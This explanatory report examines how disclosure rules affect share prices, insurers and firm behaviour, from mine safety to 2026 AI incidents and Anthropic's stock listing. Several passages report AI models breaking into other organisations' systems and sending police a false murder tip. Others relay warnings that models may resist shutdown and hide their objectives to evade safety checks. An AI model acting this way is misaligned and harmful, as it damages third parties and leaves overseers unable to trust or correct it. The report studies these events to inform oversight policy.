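These documents show only what insurers told regulators, and an underwriter could often adjust the final premium. They also omit rates for the large part of the market where insurers don't have to file them. Still, they are strong evidence that insurers had no secret store of knowledge about cyber risk.

### How ransomware changed the terms

Cyber insurers became much stricter around 2020, after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, had become frequent and expensive. Insurers raised premiums, limited what they would pay for ransoms and increasingly refused customers who lacked protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Few of the questionnaires filed up to 2017 had included a question about multi-factor authentication.

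The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) reports that total US cyber insurance premiums more than doubled between 2019 and 2021. That total depends on both the price of cover and the amount sold. For example, if premiums doubled while companies bought 50% more cover, the price of a given amount of cover would have risen by only a third.

New disclosure laws probably did not cause the change. Every state already had a breach-notification law by 2018, and the SEC did not require companies to report material cyberattacks until 2023. Breach notices also concern stolen personal data, whereas much of the cost of ransomware comes from ransoms, lost business and rebuilding computer systems. Insurers learned about those costs from customers' claims.

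The timing therefore fits claims better than disclosures, but it doesn't prove that ransomware alone caused the tightening. Employees began working from home in the same years, which gave attackers new ways in, and reinsurers could raise their prices too. Cyber policies cover many kinds of loss, and an executive at the insurer Coalition told Leader's Edge (2025) that it is hard to attribute a change in price to any one of them. A study could separate these causes by comparing renewals for companies heavily exposed to ransomware with those for companies that mainly risked losing personal data, but it would need insurers' private records.

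Even an insurer's own losses don't always determine what it charges. The magazine Leader's Edge reported that by 2025 cyber losses were rising while premiums had levelled off. It credited the market's stability partly to stricter controls insurers had imposed on customers. S&P Global, a credit rating agency, warned that flat or falling prices and a sharp rise in claims could quickly erode insurers' profits.

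## Does disclosure make firms safer, or only change what they report?

Mandatory disclosure can make people safer even when it barely moves prices or premiums, if the managers who must publish the reports change how they run the firm. Mine owners in the United States seem to have made such changes. But a firm that measures its own hazards can also make its published record look better by measuring differently, hiding the worst events, or not looking for them.

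### Mine safety records that were already public

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded that year by adding a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. Mine owners registered with the SEC must now list serious safety citations, penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of an "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for the most serious hazards. The rule has no materiality threshold.

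The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal inspectorate, had already been publishing all of this information online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and a reader had to work out which parent company owned each mine.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares 2,726 mines whose owners had to file these reports with 23,533 mines whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. After the rule took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines whose owners had to file, relative to the other mines. The injury count covered deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week. The fall in injuries amounts to about one fewer a year for every 500 full-time workers.

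Serious and minor citations both fell, which suggests that inspectors didn't become more lenient once they knew that investors would see their citations. Lenient inspectors would probably have downgraded serious violations to minor ones, which companies don't have to publish, and minor citations would have risen. The drop in injuries is also hard to fake, because failing to report an injury carries severe penalties, including prison.

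Public anger after the disaster is a more serious rival explanation, since it may have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. But Christensen and colleagues found that listed and private companies responded alike to a 2006 mining disaster, which led to a safety law covering all mines. The two groups had also followed similar trends before 2010, and listed companies didn't start selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often. The rule therefore probably improved safety.

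The improvement came with a 7.1% fall in output per hour in the affected coal mines relative to the others. Labour costs are about 12.5% of a typical mine's revenue, so the fall was equivalent to about 0.9% of revenue.

Share prices changed much less than conduct did. Over the two days after a company filed an 8-K about a dangerous mine, its abnormal return averaged −0.41%, which is significant only at the 10% level. At that average, a company worth $5 billion would lose about $20 million in market value. Among companies that filed more than once, the average was −2.02% for the first filing and −0.55% for later ones, as one would expect if investors had overlooked something about the company until the first filing.

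Before the rule, when these orders appeared only on the government website, share prices did not react to them. After the rule, prices fell by an average of 0.70% over five days. The change suggests that investors had ignored the website, but the Upper Big Branch disaster may also have made them more alert to dangerous mines. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company filed an 8-K as when the order appeared only online.

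*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020) found no market reaction to the safety incidents that coal companies disclosed in their periodic reports, or to most accidents that killed one person. Periodic reports repeat citations that may be months old, so the two findings can both be right. But together they make it doubtful that falling share prices were the main reason executives acted. They may have acted because they had to sign off on the safety record every quarter, or because they were ashamed of it. The mine study can't separate these motives from fear of the market.

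Glaeser and Guay (2017) discuss in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research* how far the result applies to other disclosures in SEC filings. For AI, the main difference is who produced the facts. Mine owners had to repeat what government inspectors found on visits the owners could not refuse. An AI developer that copied test results from its system card into its annual report would reach the same readers and need the same signatures, but it would be repeating its own account.

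### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, after the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturers that have more than ten full-time employees and handle more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report how many pounds of it they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Because all the figures came out at once, correlation between shares matters far more here than in studies of cyberattacks scattered over a decade. Bad news for manufacturers in general could have caused much of the loss.

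Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, then followed the companies' emissions and found that those whose shares had fallen most on the first day later cut emissions more than others in their industry. Their managers may have been responding to the share price. But a company with an unusually dirty first year would also tend to see a large fall in its share price and then report lower emissions the next year, even if its managers did nothing.

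A few years later, Cohen wrote in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) that disclosure had clearly led firms to cut pollution, but that nobody fully understood how. Local campaigners may have pressed them, or managers may have disliked ranking below their competitors. He also cited research in which share prices fell after bad environmental news by only as much as the expected fines and clean-up costs, with no further loss for a damaged reputation. The mechanism matters because a rule that worked through pressure from nearby residents might fail in an industry whose hazards are not local.

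House prices offer little evidence that residents drove the change. Bui and Mayer's *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* studied Massachusetts from 1987 to 1992, using postcode price indexes based on repeat sales of the same houses. Neither the first emissions figures nor the later declines in emissions had a significant effect on prices. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a price rise of more than 0.5% after a large decline in emissions. Emissions also fell no faster in places where residents seemed better able to organise.

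House prices didn't rise ahead of reported declines in pollution, which suggests that buyers didn't already know about them. Bui and Mayer suspected that the public could not make sense of the data, which listed pounds of chemicals but not the likelihood of falling ill. But Sanders later found that additional data from the inventory did lead households to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

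### Did emissions fall as much as the reports said?

Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. A simpler reason house prices might not have responded is that the air may not have become that much cleaner.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the emissions that plants reported with concentrations at EPA air monitors. Large reported cuts did not always come with similar falls at the monitors. That alone doesn't prove false reporting, because weather and other sources of pollution also affect a monitor. They therefore applied a second test, which relies on Benford's law. In many collections of naturally occurring numbers, the share that begins with the digit *d* is

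Share(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many data sets, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who invent or guess figures usually don't reproduce this pattern. The monitors' readings for lead and nitric acid followed a similar pattern, but the plants' reports did not. The reports for these two heavily regulated chemicals were therefore probably inaccurate, though the test can't show whether anyone meant to deceive. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the lead figures later became more reliable.

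Honest mistakes can be just as large. ProPublica describes a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, that reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 in 2017. The plant had started counting all the chromium material it bought and forgotten to subtract what stayed on the aircraft or in the plant's filters. When EPA staff asked about the figures, the company said they were accurate, and the error stood for four years until journalists asked again. Nobody else seems to have complained, although the figures suggested a cancer risk upwind of several schools.

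ProPublica contacted the 200 plants that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% admitted errors in their emissions reports. The rate for all plants is probably different, because a sample chosen for alarming numbers will contain many overstatements, and firms are quicker to correct those than understatements. Most plants estimate their emissions with formulas, some of them decades old, because the EPA doesn't require them to measure what leaves their chimneys. The agency usually penalises firms for failing to report rather than for reporting a wrong figure.

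AI developers have similar freedom to choose a method. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 10% of attempts. If it gets 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A developer could truthfully publish either number. The developer could also lower the model's score the next year by allowing fewer attempts or giving it worse tools, and a reader who saw only the two scores would think the model had become safer.

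### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

A company can also leave an event out altogether. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) uses data from before the SEC's 2023 rule on material cyberattacks to compare attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month outsiders revealed a withheld attack, but by only 0.7% in the month a company disclosed one itself.

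Amir and colleagues conclude that managers disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones. They estimate that managers tend to disclose once investors see about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. If an attack would reduce a company's value by $50 million and investors think it 40% likely, the share price already reflects $20 million of the loss, and disclosing the attack costs another $30 million. If investors think it only 5% likely, disclosing it costs $47.5 million, so the manager has more reason to stay silent.

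Earlier suspicion could also explain part of the gap between the two price falls. If 40% of the damage was already in the price before the company disclosed the attack, a further fall of 0.7% implies a total of about 1.2%, which is still only a third of the 3.6% fall for concealed attacks. Some of the remaining gap may reflect concealment rather than worse attacks, since investors who catch managers hiding one problem may suspect others. Nobody can observe the attacks that remain secret, and these may be milder or better hidden than those that came out.

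If severe attacks are missing from voluntary disclosures, event studies based on those disclosures will understate what an attack costs. The same would apply to AI incidents. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only some of its loss-of-control incidents, which would be a similar gap. The allegation is untested, and any unreported incidents were not necessarily worse than the reported ones.

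How clearly a law defines the duty to disclose seems to matter. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that insiders were less likely to trade shares on news of an undisclosed attack when state law plainly required the company to report it than when disclosure depended on managers' judgement. SB 53 also leaves much to the developer's judgement when a model has deceived its developer.

### What restaurant grades did for health

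In a 2003 study, Jin and Leslie estimated that the Los Angeles restaurant grades reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. Largely because of this study, both supporters and critics of disclosure mandates have accepted the grades as a success.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) argued that the health result was a mistake. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before the grades appeared. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties and found the same apparent effect.

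Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles held up when compared with central and northern California, but they agreed that it was insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. The rest of Southern California is the better comparison because it shared the outbreak. Grading could have improved hygiene there too, for example through restaurant chains, but the end of the outbreak explains the pattern without that assumption.

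The dispute leaves open whether grades affect health. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so chance can easily look like an effect in a study that covers only a few years. Ho and colleagues found that better-designed tests could miss even a substantial improvement. The other 2003 results, on inspection scores and customers' choices, do not depend on the hospital data.

Inspection scores are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a restaurant can move from 89 to 90 and get a better grade without cleaning its kitchen. Christensen and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie's finding that inspectors became more likely to give scores just above a grade cutoff once they knew customers would see the grade. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

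AI developers publish their own thresholds, above which they promise stronger safeguards. A developer that runs and scores the test and pays for the safeguards has more reason to produce a score just below the threshold than a county inspector has to be lenient with a restaurant. Outside evaluators would reduce this conflict of interest, but the restaurant inspectors were also outsiders, and they still responded to the consequences of the grade. An AI auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract would have a stronger motive for leniency than they did. Reports of actual harm are a useful check, as injuries were for the mines, but severe AI incidents may be as rare and clustered as salmonella outbreaks.

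### Why a firm might choose not to look

A law that requires a firm to report every hazard it finds makes finding one more expensive. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous flaw. A test that would certainly reveal it costs $1 million, and repairing the flaw costs $5 million. If the developer doesn't test, there is a 20% chance that an existing flaw causes an accident, which would cost the developer $100 million, so leaving it alone has an expected cost of $20 million. Finally, reporting a flaw costs $30 million in lost sales and legal fees. The developer's expected gain from testing is

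Gain = chance of flaw × (accident cost avoided − repair − cost of reporting) − cost of test

| Rule | Calculation, in $ millions | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 10% × (20 − 5) − 1 | +$0.5 million |
| Duty to report flaws found | 10% × (20 − 5 − 30) − 1 | −$2.5 million |
| Same duty, reporting costs cut to $4 million | 10% × (20 − 5 − 4) − 1 | +$0.1 million |
| Same duty, $3 million penalty for not testing | −2.5 + 3 | +$0.5 million |

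The reporting duty makes the developer want to avoid a test that would otherwise be worth running. The calculation leaves out harm to other people that the developer never pays for, so the loss to society may be much larger.

There is little direct evidence that disclosure rules discourage firms from looking for hazards, because a hazard that nobody looked for leaves no record. The factories that estimate their emissions because the law doesn't require them to measure are consistent with this effect, but the cost of measuring would be reason enough not to do it. A mine owner couldn't respond this way because the government looked for the hazards.

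### Duties to test, audits and protection

Mining law solves the problem by requiring inspectors to visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times. Requiring firms to test themselves is weaker, because they may choose a poor test. In the example, each flaw found costs the developer a net $15 million. Before running costs, a test that catches every flaw has an expected cost of $1.5 million, and one that catches a fifth of them has an expected cost of $0.3 million. Both would satisfy a rule that requires only that the developer test.

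Someone therefore has to check how the firm reached its figures. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* lists checks for large changes from one year to the next, identical figures in successive years and figures that differ from those the firm gave to other programmes. These checks can find a suspicious number but can't correct it, and they may miss a firm that steadily understates its emissions. Oregon's regulators go further by making each plant submit the calculations behind its emissions and then checking them, which is how ProPublica could establish that Boeing's federal figures were wrong. The AI equivalent would be to give auditors the test tasks, the number of attempts and the transcripts as well as the score. Illinois's audits, due from 2028, could include this kind of check if auditors get that access.

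Regulators have also tried to reduce what firms lose by reporting honestly. Cohen describes StarTrack, an EPA programme in New England that gave firms preferential treatment on compliance if they regularly audited themselves and published the results. He reports no test of whether it uncovered more violations. In the example, such a programme would work if it brought the cost of reporting a flaw below $5 million.

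Confidentiality, as under SB 53, can also lower the cost of reporting, but only by keeping the reports from investors and insurers. StarTrack instead left the results public and reduced the penalties. But a firm that expects leniency for the hazards it reports has less reason to prevent them.

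## How have investors responded to AI incidents and evaluations?

Evidence on how investors respond to AI incidents and evaluations is limited. The event studies mostly cover ordinary companies whose AI services failed. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026, were not publicly traded when they disclosed those incidents that summer. Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November, but each large price move has several possible causes.

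### Studies of past incidents

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, studied five US companies and found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. If a typical AI incident had that effect, one incident would reduce a $400 billion bank's market value by about $84 billion. The fall is nearly seven times the 3.07% fall that Block found after material cyberattacks.

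Five companies are too few to support such a large figure. If one share lost 85.2% and the other four lost 5% each, the average would still be −21.04%. The margin of error is also likely to be wide. If the five results had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error would be 20 ÷ √5, or 8.9 points. With five cases, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, so it would run from a fall of 46% to a rise of 4%. A bad earnings report at one company in the same week could also account for much of the average.

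The study also reports that the whole financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. If an industry index's abnormal returns vary by 0.5% a day, they vary by about 0.9% over three days, so a 0.13% loss across a handful of incidents could easily be due to chance.

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied a much larger sample of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. If the failures were independent and the shares fluctuated by 2% a day, this sample could reliably detect an average fall of about 0.9%. They found that failures reduced the companies' value, and that recent failures did more damage than older ones. Small companies' shares fell further than those of large companies, as they did after cyberattacks.

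Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order would make sense if investors mainly worry that companies will lose customers. Customers have reason to stop paying for a product that gives wrong answers, but an unfair decision often harms someone who isn't a customer.

### Why incident databases are hard to use

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to securities filings from before and after the incident. In half of the matched cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. When the researchers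 counted a warning about any AI harm as coverage, 26% of the matched incidents were still uncovered.

Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in these databases. An event study based on this data would therefore mostly measure how investors react to journalism rather than to disclosure by companies.

Another problem is that the dates in the databases may not be when investors learned of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues could date 1,036 of the matched incidents by when the harm began, and used the database's listing date for the other 865. Either date can be months away from when the news became public. For example, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google did not disclose this until September.

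Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research by Jiang and others that found share prices reacted less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have reacted less because the warnings had informed them. But the companies that warned about AI may also have been larger, in which case the same loss would have moved their share prices less anyway.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

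Four developers disclosed within two months that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Incident | Publicly traded at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude broke into three organisations | No |
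| 5 August | Meta | Muse broke into another company | Yes |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini broke into three companies | Yes, through Alphabet |

Investors could react to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents only by trading shares of listed companies connected to the two developers. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet own parts of Anthropic. These partners' share prices are a poor measure of investors' reaction. If a partner worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $900 billion, its stake is worth $225 billion, or 7.5% of the partner's value. A 10% fall in the developer's value should then lower the partner's share price by only 0.75%. If the partner's abnormal returns vary by 1.5% a day, a single three-day fall has to exceed about 5% to be distinguishable from chance, which would require the developer to lose roughly two-thirds of its value.

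An AI developer's partners can also be its competitors. Alphabet might gain customers from an incident at OpenAI but lose money if it led to stricter regulation of every developer. If the two effects cancelled out, Alphabet's share price would stay the same even though investors had taken the incident seriously.

The Meta and Google disclosures are better cases because investors could trade the discloser's own shares. Even so, a company worth $2 trillion would have to lose about $100 billion in market value over three days before a single event could stand out. Investors also had reasons to expect a small loss from each incident. Meta attributed its incident to a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, an outside firm, which suggests the problem was cheap to fix. Google disclosed its incident after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. By then three other developers had reported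 similar break-ins, so investors may already have suspected that Google had some too. Mine owners' share prices likewise fell less after later safety filings than after the first.

### What Anthropic told investors before it listed

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that it ran to 335 pages, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that they might gain access to other companies' systems, as Claude had already done when it broke into three organisations.

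Some less dramatic warnings may be more useful to investors. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic also warned that models had become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". Investors who rely on system cards should therefore put less weight on reassuring results.

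Investors who bought shares in November could also have known about another incident. In July, an Anthropic model interacting with randomly selected websites during a test sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it "may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police made the incident public on 9 October and criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

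No event study can measure the reaction to the prospectus, because Anthropic had no public share price beforehand. The prospectus also revealed the company's revenue and losses alongside its risks. The price investors paid in the initial public offering (IPO) is the closest substitute. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising $93.5 billion.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares evidently accepted the risks at $83, but the warnings may still have lowered the price. If investors would have paid $90 for a safer company with the same prospects, they took $7 off for the risk. The offering's success doesn't show whether investors applied such a discount, because nobody can observe what the shares would have cost without the risks.

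The risk of human extinction may hardly affect the price of Anthropic's shares relative to other investments, even if investors think extinction is likely, because those who bought government bonds instead would be no better off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A smaller disaster matters more to the share price. A 5% chance of an accident that bankrupts Anthropic but leaves the rest of the economy intact should reduce the company's value by about 5%.

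### Two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares first traded on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to go public, although Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from other businesses, had been listed for years.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's shares | Other news |
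|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed just over $97 | US share indexes at seven-month lows |
| 20 November | Down more than 10% before the market opened | Nasdaq 100 futures down 1.8% |
| 24 November | Below $83 for the first time | Report on staff safety fears; correction in US shares the week before |
| 25 November | Low of $73.85 | |
| 30 November | Up 15.9% to $106.45 | Safety delay; encryption rumours; new analyst rating |
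| 3 December | Up 8% to $121.04 | Warning about encryption |

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026). It is hard to tell how much of the next day's early fall came from the wider market, because researchers usually estimate how a share moves with the market from months of earlier returns, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only one day. If they normally move one for one with the Nasdaq 100, the market explains 1.8 points of a 10% fall and leaves 8.2 unexplained. If they normally move twice as much as the index, 6.4 points are unexplained.

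Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, described several other influences on the market that day, none of which was a safety incident. The banks running the offering had sold extra shares, investors were worried about Nvidia after its chief executive left, and Apple was planning its own AI agent.

### The fall below the offer price

Anthropic's shares fell below $83 on 24 November, the day Axios published a report on safety fears among the company's staff. The timing is weak evidence that the report caused the fall. The Straits Times pointed instead to high valuations, the cost of data centres, share sales by insiders and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had each just sold shares worth more than $280 million. Shares in SpaceX and Facebook also fell below their offer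 prices after listing, so such a fall can happen without any news about AI safety.

The result would also depend on which shares Anthropic's are compared with. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), a digest written with AI tools, cites CNBC as reporting that most large AI shares rose that day, and TechCrunch as reporting that Nvidia was down more than 7% by midday. Anthropic's fall looks specific to the company when compared with large AI shares as a group, but less so when compared with Nvidia, which had gained more than 30% the day before.

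Option prices give a rough idea of how large a move has to be before it needs an explanation. Inquisitr reports that they implied an annual volatility of 96%. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a daily standard deviation of about 6%, so a one-day change has to exceed about 12% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The fall on 24 November reached about 13% during the day. Even with no news, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of the nine daily changes between the first close and 3 December exceeded the threshold.

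### A safety delay and a higher share price

On 30 November, Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. The shares closed up 15.9%, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI.

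A delay by itself should slightly reduce the company's value, so the rise in Anthropic's shares is not clear evidence that investors reward caution. If the delay postponed all of Anthropic's profits by six weeks, and investors discount them at 10% a year, the shares would lose about 1% of their value. Investors could still welcome a delay that made an expensive accident or harsh regulation less likely, but that benefit would have to be worth about 17% of the company to explain the whole rise.

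There were reasons besides the delay for Anthropic's shares to rise. Rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to break the encryption that protects much of the internet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported an early rise of about 7% after Anthropic announced the delay, but also described the rumours. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, attributed the day's rise to the rumours. Analysts at Baird, an investment bank, began covering the company the same day and predicted a price of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. The shares had also already started to recover, rising 24% from their low on 25 November to close at $91.88 on the Friday before the announcement.

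By Monday evening it was clear that the rumours were exaggerated. Anthropic's research had found weaknesses in a technique for resisting future quantum computers, but posed no immediate threat to current encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, which republished a Wall Street Journal report. Tangermann reported that the shares were still holding their gains on Tuesday morning. This counts somewhat against the rumours as the sole cause, because the price should then have dropped once investors knew they were exaggerated. But investors may also have been impressed by the actual result.

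Chance alone is a less likely explanation for this rise than for the earlier fall. If daily moves had a standard deviation of 6%, the chance of at least one move of 15.9% or more in nine days would be about 7%. News probably moved the shares, but the price alone is not enough to identify which news.

### When a dangerous capability is good news

The same news about AI capabilities can raise the price of some assets and lower the price of others. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies then urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption quickly. The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) reported that shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike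 and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 13% in early trading the next day, while bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell to a two-year low.

Anthropic's shares reached a record $122.18 during the day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Investors may have seen the warning as proof of what its models could do, or they may simply have continued a six-session rally.

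The rise in cybersecurity shares is easier to explain, because the companies' statement encouraged every organisation to pay for better protection. The rise doesn't show how dangerous investors thought the discoveries were. Other federal officials said the same week that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

A capability evaluation can likewise be both good and bad news about a company. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. Someone worried about AI systems building their own successors would find this alarming, while a shareholder might expect better products sooner. OpenAI's decision in September to rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability was evidence both that criminals could do more damage with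 the model and that it could do more difficult work for paying customers.

For the developer, the effect of an evaluation on its value is roughly

Change in value = added profit − added liability − added cost of regulation

where each term is the present value of what investors expect. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model completes far more cyberattack tasks than its predecessor. Investors expect $30 billion more profit from the more capable model, $10 billion more liability for attacks and $5 billion more spending on compliance. A developer worth $1 trillion gains $15 billion, and its share price rises 1.5%, even though investors have fully priced the danger.

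### Ignored, already known or outweighed?

As with other disclosures, if a share price does not fall after bad safety news, investors may have ignored the risk or already known about it. With AI developers, investors may also have thought the good news about capability mattered more.

Investors almost certainly noticed Anthropic's warning about humanity, which made headlines the day the prospectus appeared. They may have missed less striking passages, such as the one about measuring alignment. If so, Anthropic's share price should fall later, as other companies' did after they changed their risk-factor disclosures, but two weeks of trading is too short to test this.

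More plausibly, investors already knew the main risks. Anthropic's leaders had discussed them publicly for years, and the summer's break-ins and the false murder tip all came out before the listing. But that knowledge should have lowered the share price from the start. In late November, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, which shows little sign of a large discount, though the multiple might have been higher if investors had thought the company safe.

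The reaction to the encryption news fits the view that good news about capability outweighs the danger, at least for the developer. Investors could also have reacted this way because they are indifferent to harms the company never has to pay for.

Option and debt prices could help separate these explanations. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it pays off when the share falls sharply. If investors think an evaluation makes both large profits and a ruinous accident more likely, the share price and the price of protection against a crash could rise together. If they ignore the danger, demand for that protection should not rise. Lenders bear losses if a developer goes bankrupt but receive only the agreed interest if it prospers, so the price of its debt should respond more to the danger and less to the promise of higher profits.

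## How have insurers responded to AI incidents and evaluations?

Insurers, like lenders, bear losses without sharing in a developer's profits, so good news about a model's capabilities does little to offset their risk of loss. Some insurers have excluded AI from ordinary business policies, but mostly before the incidents of summer 2026. Afterward, cyber insurers mostly clarified their cover instead of removing it.

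| Date | Insurers and brokers | AI laws and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Standard exclusions for generative AI published | |
| January 2026 | Insurers can start using the exclusions | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Filings to use them reach a monthly peak | |
| 21 July – 5 August 2026 | | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclose break-ins |
| August 2026 | Cyber insurers review their policy wordings | |
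| October 2026 | Marsh objects to AI exclusions | Anthropic's prospectus becomes public |

### Verisk's three exclusions

A commercial general liability policy pays when somebody sues a business over an injury, damaged property or a wrong such as defamation. Many American insurers use standard wording for these policies written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO's new exclusions apply to any trained model that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Each exclusion is optional and removes different coverage.

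| Form | Injury and property damage | Defamation and similar wrongs |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Still covered | Excluded |
| CG 35 08, for policies on products and finished work | Excluded | Not part of this cover |

The broadest form of the exclusion applies to any claim that arises out of generative AI. Suppose a builder uses a chatbot only to choose the size of one beam. If the beam fails and injures someone, the insurer could refuse to pay. Courts may not let insurers go that far. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* points out that courts usually read exclusions narrowly, in the customer's favour.

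The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote its own, wider exclusion in 2025. It applies to policies that protect directors from personal liability or cover professional mistakes, and it removes coverage for claims arising from any use or development of AI. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, which seems broad enough to include a spam filter.

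### Why a filing does not show use

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to adopt ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own equivalents. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state records up to 31 July and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports that monthly filings in support of the forms had peaked at 413 in February.

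These figures don't support the headline about "thousands" of policies because they count filings, and one insurer that files the same form in 40 states could account for 40 of them. A record in force means that the insurer is allowed to use the wording, which could appear on every policy it sells or on none. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically and that it told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions.

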